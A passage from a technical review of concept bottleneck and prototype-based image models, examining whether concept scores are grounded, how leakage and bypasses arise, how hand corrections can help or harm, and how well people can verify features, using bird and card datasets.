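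Some disagreements arise because the species label includes a feature that the photograph doesn't show, such as the leg colour of a bird whose legs are hidden. More often, in about 64% of disagreements, the crowdworker saw a feature that the species label counts as absent, for instance because only a minority of the species' photographs show it. Males and females may differ in plumage, and the majority vote removes the difference. The crowdworkers also made mistakes, such as labelling the body and tail of a bird when only its head was visible.

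Species labels reward an extractor for ignoring such details, because it can reach 100% concept accuracy by always recognising the species and looking up its labels. Saralajew and colleagues also argue that an extractor needs cues to the species to score well above 82%, because one that reported what each photograph shows would disagree with the species labels as often as the crowdworkers did.

That conclusion is too strong, because it treats the crowdworkers' mistakes as accurate descriptions of the photographs. Suppose, using invented rates, that the species labels match what the photographs show on 90% of pairs, and that crowdworkers make random errors on 10% of pairs. The crowdworkers' labels would then agree with the species labels on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs, which is the observed figure, but a perfectly grounded extractor would agree with the species labels on 90%. Standard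 CBMs reach about 95% to 97%, so they probably still rely on species cues to some extent, but we can't tell how much from the labels alone.

Saralajew and colleagues then measured how well the concepts identify a species. They gave three kinds of classifier only the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph. The best, a small neural network, classified 37.5% of test images correctly. CBMs and CEMs commonly exceed 70%.

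Saralajew and colleagues stress that the 37.5% is not a strict ceiling. The labels contain errors, and a yes-or-no label omits detail that an extractor could legitimately detect, such as how thick a beak is. The classifiers also had only 4,796 training images, or about 24 per species. So a model with 70% accuracy may still be grounded, but someone has to find out where the extra accuracy comes from.

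### How much of the answer is in the displayed scores?

One possible source is a bypass, through which the prediction uses information that the displayed concept scores do not show. To look for one, Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted a linear probe that predicted the species from the displayed scores alone. If the model's own head is much more accurate than the probe, the head is probably using information beyond those scores. They call this difference in accuracy the bypass gap.

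| Training labels | Model | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy, own head | Species accuracy, probe on scores | Bypass gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By species | CEM | 94.9% | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 |
| By species | CBM | 94.8% | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 |
| By image | CEM | 79.8% | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 |
| By image | CBM | 80.2% | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 |

A CEM's head uses a vector for each concept, while the user sees only a probability, so a gap is unsurprising. A linear probe fitted to the vectors recovered most or all of the missing accuracy, reaching 75.0% with species labels and 68.6% with image labels. This also shows that a linear probe can match the head when the information is available.

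The standard CBM's gap needs a different explanation because its head receives only the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues mention a possible dependence on other pathways, but also note that the head was trained together with the extractor, while the probe was fitted afterwards. This difference in training is more likely the cause. If so, gaps of up to 3.6 points can appear without any bypass. The CEM's gap of 15.3 points with image labels is far larger than that, but its gap of 7.2 points with species labels is less conclusive evidence of a bypass.

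For models trained with species labels, rounding the scores had almost no effect on the probe's accuracy, which went from 69.7% to 69.5% for the CEM. The rounded scores approximate a list of attributes unique to each species, so they can identify the species without any extra information from the decimals. With image labels, rounding lowered the probe's accuracy for the CEM from 52.2% to 38.8%.

### What happens when the extractor sees less?

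Even without a bypass, a score can carry species information if the extractor computes it from the wrong part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues investigated this by limiting how much of the image each score could use. They compared ResNet50, a standard network whose features can depend on most or all of the image, with versions of BagNet, in which each feature depends on one small square patch.

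At every position in the image, their extractor computes a separate vector zᵢ for each concept i and compares its direction with that of a learned vector pᵢ. The concept score is the best match anywhere in the image:

sᵢ(x) = max over positions of cos(zᵢ, pᵢ).

With BagNet, each score depends on exactly one patch. The researchers trained the extractors on species labels, froze them, and fitted a linear probe to measure how well the scores predicted the species.

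| Area available to each feature | Training | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 0.93 | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 0.83 | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 0.80 | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 0.74 | 16% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 0.72 | 55% |

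Much of the species information in ResNet50's scores seems to come from outside any single small patch. Some use of a wider area is legitimate, because a person also needs more than 9 pixels to judge the shape of a wing or a pattern of stripes, and the fall in concept accuracy partly reflects this. The networks may also differ in other ways. Saralajew and colleagues did not test every combination of design choices, and they don't claim to have measured exactly how much each one affects accuracy.

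With 33-pixel patches, adding the task loss through joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. The scores therefore predicted the species better but were less accurate for the attributes they were named after. Concept accuracy did not fall in the joint CUB model of Koh and colleagues, but that extractor could use the whole image and so could reduce both losses by recognizing the species.

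Saralajew and colleagues also examined the lengths of the vectors. A standard CBM computes a score as ‖w‖ ‖z‖ cos θ, where z is a feature vector shared by all the concepts, w is the weight vector for one concept, and θ is the angle between them. A longer z can push many scores towards their extremes at once, regardless of which concepts the photograph shows. In one CBM, the product of the two lengths explained 99.7% of the variation in scores. Fixing both lengths lowered concept accuracy only slightly, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but lowered species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, so the lengths contained much of the information the head used to predict species.

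The 43% for 33-pixel patches is close to the 37.5% that the crowdworkers' labels support. With image labels, the same design gave 25%. A similar amount of information can come from different evidence, and tracing the patches showed that it often did. The similar percentages therefore don't show that the scores contain only what the concepts contain.

### The head stands in for the tail

With BagNet, the best-matching patch is the evidence for a score, so no saliency method is needed to find it. Saralajew and colleagues checked how often the centre of that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the annotated body part, in images 224 pixels wide. They included only concepts that were present, visible and correctly predicted. The extractor never received the part positions during training.

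| Body part named in the concept | Trained on species labels | Trained on image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When training gave every image of a species the same concept labels, the extractor predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. Any patch that identifies a crow predicts all of a crow's labels, and the head is a particularly good guide to a bird's species. Labeling each image individually weakened this shortcut, because two birds with similar heads could now have different wing labels.

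The improvement was only partial. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so patches chosen at random would land near a given part about that often. Even with image labels, the results for tails and legs are no better than chance. Saralajew and colleagues also looked at pairs of concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a white belly and a white back. The patch was closer to the correct part in 51.9% of cases with species labels and 56.9% with image labels, where chance is 50%.

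Small patches therefore made it possible to measure grounding exactly but did not produce it, because the labels determined which patch the extractor learned to use.

### Scores that barely move

In a CEM, no single patch determines a concept's score, so Saralajew and colleagues tested the model by occlusion. They blurred the body part that belonged to each concept and compared the change in the score with the change from blurring a random area or an unrelated part. They used a CEM and the 33-pixel BagNet model, both trained on species labels.

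Blurring the relevant part lowered the CEM's scores by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area and 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The head predicts the species from the concept vectors, which evidently changed even though the displayed probabilities hardly did. A user would therefore have learned almost nothing from the scores about why the prediction changed.

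In the BagNet model, the average drop was 0.437, which was 0.355 more than for a random area and 0.153 more than for an unrelated part. The two models' drops are not comparable, as Saralajew and colleagues warn, because BagNet's scores run from −1 to 1 and the CEM's from 0 to 1, and the models also differ in their networks, image preparation and test cases. In addition, when a probability is close to 0 or 1, a large change in the logit may barely change it. Each model's response to the right part can still be compared with its response to the controls, and by that measure the CEM's scores barely responded to the evidence.

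BagNet's scores did respond to local evidence, but often outside the part the concept names. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring the named part lowered the scores for other concepts by only 0.135. CBMs that take their concepts from a language model instead of human labels show similar insensitivity. Saralajew and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jeon and colleagues in which such scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted.

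Saralajew and colleagues accept Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that some extra information is useful when the concept list is incomplete. But they object to crediting the concepts for the model's accuracy before anyone has checked where that accuracy comes from.

### Playing cards with better labels

If labels determine which evidence an extractor learns to use, better labels should improve grounding without any change to the model. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested this in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), using artificial images of three playing cards. Each concept was a particular card, such as the four of clubs, and the task was to name the poker hand. The labels were always correct, and every card labelled as present was visible.

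In two versions of the dataset, the cards appeared in many combinations. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method that passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. For most concepts, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance fell on the correct card, whereas an even spread over three cards would put about a third there. This result depends on a saliency map, which has the weaknesses described above. However, the method did distinguish between models, because a standard network trained without concept labels spread its relevance over all three cards.

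In another version, each type of hand always contained the same three cards, just as every crow in CUB has the same attributes. The maps for most concepts no longer picked out the correct card, yet concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than in the versions where grounding succeeded. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so an extractor could detect either one and correctly report both. The four of clubs appeared in two types of hand, with different other cards in each, and its map picked out the correct card.

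## What does correcting a concept by hand show?

Saliency maps and experiments that blur body parts show what affects a concept score, but not how the score affects the prediction. Interventions test that effect by correcting a wrong score, which should improve the prediction.

### Correcting knees and birds

A probe may find that an ordinary network's activations contain information about a narrow joint space. But Koh and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to edit those activations to change only that concept, so it is hard to test whether the concept affects the arthritis grade. In a CBM, a researcher can simply overwrite the concept's score.

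Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by using the recorded concept labels as the correct values. For the knee x-rays, they corrected up to ten clinical concepts, in an order chosen beforehand from validation data. Correcting two concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grade that runs from 0 to 3. Most of the concept labels came from a single radiologist, and the model's accuracy was comparable to a radiologist's before any corrections. The researchers took this as a hint that the two together might do better than either alone, but said that only careful studies with people could confirm it.

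For the birds, correcting groups of related attributes in random order improved accuracy substantially. A large gain took several groups, probably because many of the attributes were irrelevant to the bird being classified.

Correcting concepts by hand did not help every model. A joint model for the knees with a very low weight on the concept loss became slightly less accurate when given the true concept values. Corrections also helped less with a linear head than with a three-layer one, although the two designs were about equally accurate without corrections. On CUB, corrections helped independent models more than sequential or joint ones. Only independent models train their heads on true concept values, so the heads of the other models are less suited to corrected values.

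Koh and colleagues concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy are not enough to predict how well corrections will work, which was a good reason to measure corrections separately. Researchers still do this by correcting more and more concepts and plotting the error at each step, a procedure that Almudévar and colleagues call standardised. Espinosa Zarlenga lists the response to corrections, or "intervenability", as one of three common measures of a concept-based model, alongside task and concept accuracy.

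The curves depend on how researchers run the test. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* compared several rules for choosing which concept to correct next, and found that their results varied considerably with the training method, the data and the effort each correction takes. Koh and colleagues describe their bird results as optimistic, because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and every bird of a species has the same labels. A real birder who accurately described an unusual crow would sometimes enter a value that the model's second stage does not associate with crows.

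### The corrected value doesn't come from the extractor

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its models' accuracy rises steadily with each corrected group of concepts, and concludes that they "truly leverage accurate concept information". That conclusion is reasonable for the head but doesn't extend to the extractor, because correcting a concept discards the extractor's output for it.

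When a person corrects all the concepts, the prediction is f(c), and the extractor g plays no part in it. The 112 CUB attributes determine the species, so an independent model given all their true values would reach 100% accuracy even if its extractor produced random numbers. With that extractor, accuracy would rise from about 0.5% to 100%, whereas a model that started at 76% could gain only 24 points. A steep curve can therefore mean that the extractor was poor.

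Partial corrections do depend on the extractor, since it still supplies the remaining scores. But they can change more than the concept. Almudévar and colleagues point out that if a score contains other information, knowing the true concept isn't enough to choose a replacement value. In the earlier example of logits of 5 and 8 for a thick beak, suppose the standard replacement value is 8. A birder who confirms that a bird with a logit of 5 has a thick beak will raise the logit by 3, which may change the prediction even though the model was already right about the beak. In Almudévar and colleagues' experiments, standard CBMs sometimes made more errors as more concepts were corrected, which they attribute to this kind of leakage.

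Entering wrong values on purpose also tests the head. If the prediction depends on the concept scores, false values should lower accuracy noticeably, perhaps by as much as true values raise it. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tried both true and false values and found that accuracy rose and fell more in models with a stricter bottleneck. The paper calls this responsiveness and warns that it does not directly measure leakage. Neither test changes the image, so neither shows what the extractor responds to.

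### Changing the bird instead of the score

The reverse test changes the concept in the image and leaves the model unchanged. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) created *SUB*, a set of 38,400 artificial bird pictures, for this purpose. Each shows one of 33 CUB species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

Image generators asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown often draw an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps they averaged the two wherever they were similar, which carried the yellow crown into the first picture. They discarded the second picture at the end. An automatic filter kept the best 50 of 500 pictures for each combination of species and attribute, and human checkers removed attributes and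 combinations that had not come out well. For the 17 attributes that the pictures share with the usual CUB list, people judged 98.9% to be correct.

The table shows how often each model detected the new attribute and how often it correctly reported that the old one was gone.

| | New attribute detected | Old attribute reported absent |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| CBM, joint | 34.3% | 54.0% |
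| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% |

Both CBMs had a concept accuracy of about 97% on ordinary CUB photographs. For the blue jay with the yellow crown, the CBM listed exactly the attributes of an ordinary blue jay. CBMs trained on labels for individual photographs were no better at detecting new attributes (32.8% and 27.1%), though they reported the old attribute less often.

Bader and colleagues describe the detection rates as worse than chance, which they set at 50%. That is a poor baseline, because most attributes are absent from most birds, which makes "absent" a sensible default when the evidence is unclear. The human figure is also not quite comparable, since people chose one option from each group while the CBMs judged every attribute separately. Generated pictures may also differ from photographs in ways that cause an extractor to make errors. Defaulting to "absent"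 and these picture differences could explain many of the missed attributes. They are a less natural explanation for why the CBMs still reported the old attributes in nearly half of the pictures that no longer showed them. A CBM that identified the species and reported its usual attributes would make this error.

A grounded score should also stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Koh and colleagues tested this by cutting the birds out of their photographs and giving each species its own type of background during training, then shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The joint CBM misidentified 48.2% of the birds, compared with 62.7% for an ordinary network, so predicting concepts first made the model less dependent on the background. But its concept error was 6.9%, more than twice the 3.1% of the joint model trained and tested on ordinary photographs.

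### Four possible results

Suppose a researcher runs both tests on a "thick beak" score, first correcting the score when it is wrong and then thickening the beak in a picture.

| Correcting the score helps | Changing the beak changes the score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The extractor responds to beaks, and the head uses the score as its name suggests. |
| Yes | No | The head has learned what a thick beak implies, but the extractor infers it from something else. |
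| No | Yes | The extractor responds to beaks, but the head ignores the score or expects it to carry other information. |
| No | No | Neither test supports the name. |

The first result is the best available from these two tests, but it doesn't rule out leakage. The score might respond to plumage as well as beaks, so the researcher should also change the plumage and check that the score stays the same.

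Independent CBMs trained on CUB seem to give the second result for many attributes. They responded best to corrections in Koh and colleagues' experiments, but a model of the same type missed most of the changed attributes in Bader and colleagues' pictures. A birder can improve such a model's predictions by entering what she sees. If she doesn't, the scores may describe a typical member of the species instead of the bird in front of her, and they are most likely to be wrong for the unusual birds she would want to check.

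The third result can have a harmless cause. If body size already settles whether a bird is a raven, the head may give the beak concept almost no weight, so correcting it will change little. The cause can also be more serious, such as a bypass that supplies the same information from elsewhere. Researchers can tell these apart by checking whether the correction should have mattered, for instance by training a separate head on the true concept values and comparing how it responds to the same correction.

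Failing both tests leaves a user with little more than an ordinary hidden unit that has a name attached.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes the usual objection that leakage makes corrections unreliable, and argues that many concept-based models would be too inaccurate to use without leakage. Developers can't foresee every concept a task requires, so the image X usually contains information about the label Y that the listed concepts C do not (I(Y; X | C) > 0). A model can use that information only if some part of its representation carries more than the concepts.

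He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The representation of concept i has two parts, C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a remainder Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. R stands for all the remainders together.

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain everything in the image that helps to predict the label beyond the true concepts.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where Ĉ₋ᵢ stands for the representations of the other concepts and C₋ᵢ for their true values. The part that a correction changes adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

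If "tail shape" is missing from the list, for example, R should contain information about the tail. Information about the beak should be in the number a birder overwrites when she corrects the beak, and not also in R, which her correction would not change.

To encourage this arrangement, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = average task loss after every listed concept has its true value.

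He proves that minimising L_int maximises sufficiency, provided that corrections change only the intended parts and the head is flexible enough to make the best use of its inputs. Localisation is harder to train for directly. He hypothesises that it follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the true beak value always appears in one place during training, it is simpler for the head to read beak information from there than for the extractor to store a second copy elsewhere.

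The main experiment used CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. A hybrid CBM's head received 500 unnamed activations in addition to the 22 concept scores. Without L_int, large hybrid models hardly responded to corrections. With L_int, the hybrid's accuracy improved as corrections were added. Even before any correction, it identified 73.3% of birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939.

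Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the weights in the two linear heads. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for a species in the hybrid were also in the independent model's top five. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.5, and a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.0. He asks why anyone who considers the independent model interpretable should not say the same of the hybrid.

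The largest weights don't show how much the unnamed activations contribute in total. Five hundred small weights can contribute more than five large ones, particularly if the activations they multiply are large. The unnamed activations clearly contributed a good deal here, because after several corrections the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. A user who reads the named scores would see part of the calculation but could not reconstruct the answer from them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage explains no more and is much less accurate. This is a fair defence of the hybrid as a tool, but it also means that the named concepts do not explain the additional accuracy.

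In his results on a set of animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts, joint CBMs trained with L_int were more accurate than independent ones before correction, but became less accurate as he corrected their scores. These models have no separate remainder, so each correction erased the extra information that had leaked into the score.

### Corrections can work without a concept loss

Espinosa Zarlenga's most surprising experiment used an ordinary network with no penalty for wrong concept scores. He assigned each of the 22 concepts to a neuron near the end of the network, and used the concept labels only to overwrite those neurons when computing L_int. After training, the network responded well to corrections. The neurons also came to resemble their concepts somewhat, with an average AUC of 0.81.

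He presents this as evidence that L_int encourages localisation. The AUC of 0.81 is well above the 0.5 expected by chance, but well below the 0.94 of the models trained to predict the concepts. The head had learned how to respond when a person enters "thick beak", but the neuron's own value was a much less reliable guide to whether the beak was thick. So a network can respond correctly to a concept a person supplies without detecting that concept well itself.

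Successful corrections are evidence that people who can supply correct values for the tested concepts, on images like those in the test, can expect better predictions on average. This matters for oversight because it lets an expert put her knowledge into the model. But successful corrections do not establish that an uncorrected score means what its name suggests. That claim can be tested by changing the concept in the image, as Bader and colleagues did, so it avoids Espinosa Zarlenga's objection that claims about leakage and interpretability are often too vague to test.

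### When a true value makes the prediction worse

Verghese and colleagues show that sufficiency and localisation don't even guarantee useful corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors, so the paper refines his proposal as much as it criticises it. For any set S of corrected concepts, it defines intervention harm as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the expected task loss after correcting the concepts in S and R_∅ is the expected loss with no corrections. A positive value means that true information has made the model worse on average. The harm is partial if S leaves out some of the listed concepts, as it usually will when a model has a hundred of them and a busy user.

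Their proof uses a small artificial model. To illustrate it with birds, suppose the model predicts a number y that is 1 higher if the beak is thick and 3 higher if the tail is forked. Each feature is present in half of the birds, independently of the other, and only the beak is on the concept list. The model also has one unnamed activation, z, which is 1 if the tail value differs from the model's beak score and 0 if they are the same. The head compares z with the beak score to work out the tail value, then adds up the points for both features.

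Suppose a bird has a thick beak and no fork in its tail, so that y = 1, but the extractor misses the thick beak.

| | True value | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak score | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unnamed activation z | | 0 | 0 |
| Tail, as worked out by the head | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction of y | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Squared error | | 1 | 9 |

Correcting the beak leaves z unchanged, so the head now gets the tail wrong, and the tail matters more. If the extractor misjudges 1% of beaks, correcting them raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 0.09. Yet localisation holds exactly, because the beak score adds one bit of information about y to what z provides, just as the true beak value would. Sufficiency nearly holds, because z provides 0.92 of the one bit about y that the true beak value doesn't. If a forked tail were worth 100 points instead of 3, the correction would raise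 the average squared error from 0.01 to 100, but the amounts of information would stay the same.

The example shows that the two conditions are not a guarantee, but L_int, which measures the loss after correction, would penalise this model. Espinosa Zarlenga had also warned that no property of the representation can ensure useful corrections by itself, because corrections depend on how the head uses the representation.

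L_int has a different weakness. It covers only the case where every concept is correct. With the rule y = c₁ XOR c₂, for example, the prediction is still right when both concept scores are wrong. Correcting one score makes the prediction wrong, so a user who stops there is worse off than one who corrected nothing. Correcting the other score makes the prediction right again.

Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic objective, L_mono, which penalises any correction that increases the loss:

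L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

During training, they repeatedly pick a random set of concepts that are already correct and one more to correct. They keep this penalty from directly changing the concept scores, so it acts on the head and the unnamed activations.

They first tested it on artificial data with five listed concepts, where they could try all 120 orders of correction. With neither objective, 84% of the orders included a harmful step. Adding L_mono to L_int reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. On CUB, they trained hybrid models on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and tried 512 random orders for each. L_int alone changed the average harm after all 50 corrections from 0.0198 to −0.0019, a slight benefit, but 91.2% of the orders still left the model worse at some point than before any correction. With both objectives, this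 fell to 51.4%, and the average largest partial harm fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. In both experiments, when the missing concepts mattered more to the task, full correction tended to do more harm, and more of the orders tended to cause harm.

The 91.2% includes very small harms, because it counts any increase in average loss above 0.00000001. A harm of 0.0054 corresponds to lowering the probability of the correct species by about half a percent of its value. But these are averages over all the test images, and a correction that is harmless on average can still spoil the prediction for one bird or one patient. The random orders may also differ from the ones a real user would choose, and Verghese and colleagues note that some of them produce implausible combinations of concepts.

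Training for good corrections did not make the concept scores more accurate. Their mean squared error was 0.141 with neither objective, 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both.

Harm can also be low because the head makes little use of the named concepts. A head that did not use them at all would have zero harm for every set of corrections, and L_mono would not penalise it. The CUB models trained with L_int alone were close to this on average, since supplying the true values of all 50 concepts reduced their loss by only 0.0019. A model that is safe to correct is useful to an overseer only if the corrections also improve its predictions.

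## Can people verify features by inspecting them?

A person can also check a feature by looking at what it responds to and judging whether that fits the feature's name. She might look at the photographs that give the feature its highest values, an image generated to maximize the feature's value, or the prototypes the model compares its input to.

### The nine best pictures

Suppose the nine photographs with the highest "thick beak" scores all show ravens with massive beaks. The ravens also share black plumage and a large body, so the pictures would support the names "black plumage" and "large body" just as well. If 2,000 photographs in the dataset score above 0.5 and so count as thick-beaked, these nine are less than half a percent of them. The photographs further down the range may include black birds with thin beaks, and the head uses their scores too.

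The name a unit receives also depends on the collection of images used. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied network dissection to one scene-recognition network, using two collections of labelled images. Of the 123 units they named, 60 received very different names from the two collections. One unit was labelled a "pool table" detector with one collection and a "horse" detector with the other.

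Artificial images avoid this dependence on a collection. A program starts from random noise, then repeatedly computes how each pixel affects the score and changes every pixel slightly to raise it. But the result may look unlike any image the extractor processes in use. For example, a developer could give an extractor an extra branch that raises the "thick beak" score only for one artificial texture. Every photograph would get the same score as before, but the program might now produce the texture instead of a beak. A developer could also use such a branch to make the program draw a perfect beak while the scores for real photographs depend on plumage.

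### Drawing fifty detections at random

Random sampling removes the bias towards extreme cases. The checker takes all the photographs in which the model reports a thick beak, draws 50 at random and looks at each one. If a share p of all the detections is wrong, the chance of drawing 50 correct ones is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

If a person checks 50 detections of a feature and finds no errors, the feature's error rate could still be as high as about 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would require checking 299 detections without finding an error. Checking 50 detections for each of the 112 concepts usually used from CUB would take 5,600 judgements.

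Inspecting only the examples where an extractor detected a feature doesn't show which cases it missed. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, trained an extractor to detect features of emails, such as a request for a reply. According to the dataset's labels, 33 of 1,000 test emails contained such a request. The reported precision (0.89) and recall (0.24) imply that the extractor flagged nine emails, eight of them correctly, and missed 25. Someone who inspected only those nine would think the extractor worked well. Sampling the unflagged emails could reveal the misses, but a random sample of 50 would have more than a one-in-four chance of containing none of the 25.

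Even a large sample of both kinds shows only whether the score is right, not which part of the bird it depends on.

### When the head matches the stomach

ProtoPNet shows its user pairs of image patches, one from the new photograph and one from a training photograph, and the user judges what they have in common. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that this explanation works only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They trained ProtoPNets on CUB with three image networks and found pairs that the network rated as similar but a person would not, and the reverse.

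In one experiment, the researchers took a correctly classified photograph in which the network had matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as a head to a head. They searched for faint noise that would lower the similarity there and raise it somewhere else. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people don't notice. In one example, the network then matched the prototype of a head to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity than it had given to the bird's head. The network still classified all the altered photographs correctly, so checking its predictions would not have revealed the problem.

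The other experiment used JPEG compression, which leaves faint marks in an image. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. When they tested the network on uncompressed rather than compressed photographs of the first 100 species, similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, although the two versions looked much the same to people. Accuracy fell too. The network had learned to use the compression marks as evidence, but a user who saw only two matching patches of plumage would have had no reason to suspect this.

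The noise experiment uses deliberately added noise that ordinary photographs don't contain. The compression experiment is more worrying because real datasets often combine images from different sources. If one hospital supplied most of the healthy scans and another most of the diseased ones, traces of the scanner could have the same effect as the compression marks. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their work as a call for caution and accept that prototypes are often useful. They found that training on altered images made the models more robust but less accurate. They also point out that flaws are easy to spot in pictures of birds but harder in medical images, where people may be hoping to learn something new from the network.

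### A table that links pictures to concepts

ProtoPNet's prototypes have no names. The Prototype-Grounded Concept Models of Colamonaco and colleagues add names by giving each prototype a list of concepts. The model makes a prediction in four steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair and lips in a photograph of a face, and masks everything else.
2. An encoder converts each part into a vector z and compares it with the vector eⱼ of every prototype j. The model turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1: qⱼ = exp(sim(z, eⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, eₖ)).
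3. Each prototype has a probability for each concept. The model averages these probabilities using the weights, and reports the concept as present if the average is above 0.5.
4. The head predicts the answer from the rounded concepts of all the parts. In the experiments, the head was a small neural network.

A user can read the table of prototypes and concepts row by row and check that each picture shows the concepts on its list. But defining "red" as resemblance to a prototype with red on its list is exact only when one prototype receives nearly all the weight. Suppose a part has a weight of 0.4 on a blue prototype and 0.3 on each of two red ones. The weighted average for red is 0.6, so the model classifies the part as red even though its closest prototype is blue.

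Two design choices make the pictures more trustworthy. Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the closest image part from the training data, much as ProtoPNet ties each prototype to a training patch. It also computes each prototype's vector from its picture, so the vector can't contain information that the picture lacks.

These constraints cost little accuracy, as the table shows. Concept accuracy here is balanced, which means that present and absent concepts count equally.

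| Dataset | Concepts, CBM | Concepts, prototype model | Task, CBM | Task, prototype model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of coloured digits | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Celebrity faces | 81.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| CUB birds | 89.9% | 90.0% | 63.6% | 63.4% |

A user can correct, delete or add prototypes. To test corrections and deletions, Colamonaco and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the 3s in the digit data as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s, which put the wrong digit on some prototypes' lists. Deleting those prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their lists raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. A standard CBM has no table of prototypes to edit, so its user would have to correct the same mistake image by image.

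The table also lets one correction fix several concepts. When a user says a bird's wing is black, the model can rule out every prototype without a black wing, which changes its other concept predictions. This worked especially well on CUB, where concepts are strongly correlated. Ordinary corrections worked better on the faces.

### Can a user verify the match?

Colamonaco and colleagues call the meaning of their concepts verifiable. The table lets a user verify that a picture of a red wing has "red" on its list, but not that the next image part the encoder matches to this picture will also be red. Hoffmann and colleagues manipulated matches of this kind in ProtoPNet, and Colamonaco and colleagues report no similar test of their own model. A user can still compare the two pictures for any single prediction, but she has to judge each match separately.

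On CUB, even this check is weak, because the model treats the whole photograph as one part. Each row of the table shows an entire bird with all its attributes, and nothing indicates which part of a new bird led to the match. The encoder receives the output of an image network rather than pixels, and Colamonaco and colleagues had already trained that network to recognise both species and attributes. With 350 prototypes for 200 species, the model could find the most similar bird and copy its attributes, much like an extractor that recognises the species and looks up its labels.

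The table can also become too long to read. With the usual 112 concepts, 350 prototypes would give 39,200 entries. Colamonaco and colleagues note that more prototypes improve accuracy but take more work to check. To support their claim that people can inspect the concepts, they show example rows but report no experiments with human participants.

### Understanding the tree but not the features

When researchers did ask people to judge prototypes, the results were poor. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through Mechanical Turk. The studies tested ProtoPNet; ProtoTree, a decision tree in which each step checks whether a certain prototype appears in the photograph; and two methods that produce heatmaps. The researchers used birds because most people can't identify the species unaided, and hid the species names so that participants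 had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four predictions for the same bird and picked the correct one.

| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct prediction | 73.2% | 66.0% | 50% |
| Accepted a wrong prediction | 53.6% | 62.8% | 50% |
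| Picked the correct prediction from four | 54.5% | 33.8% | 25% |

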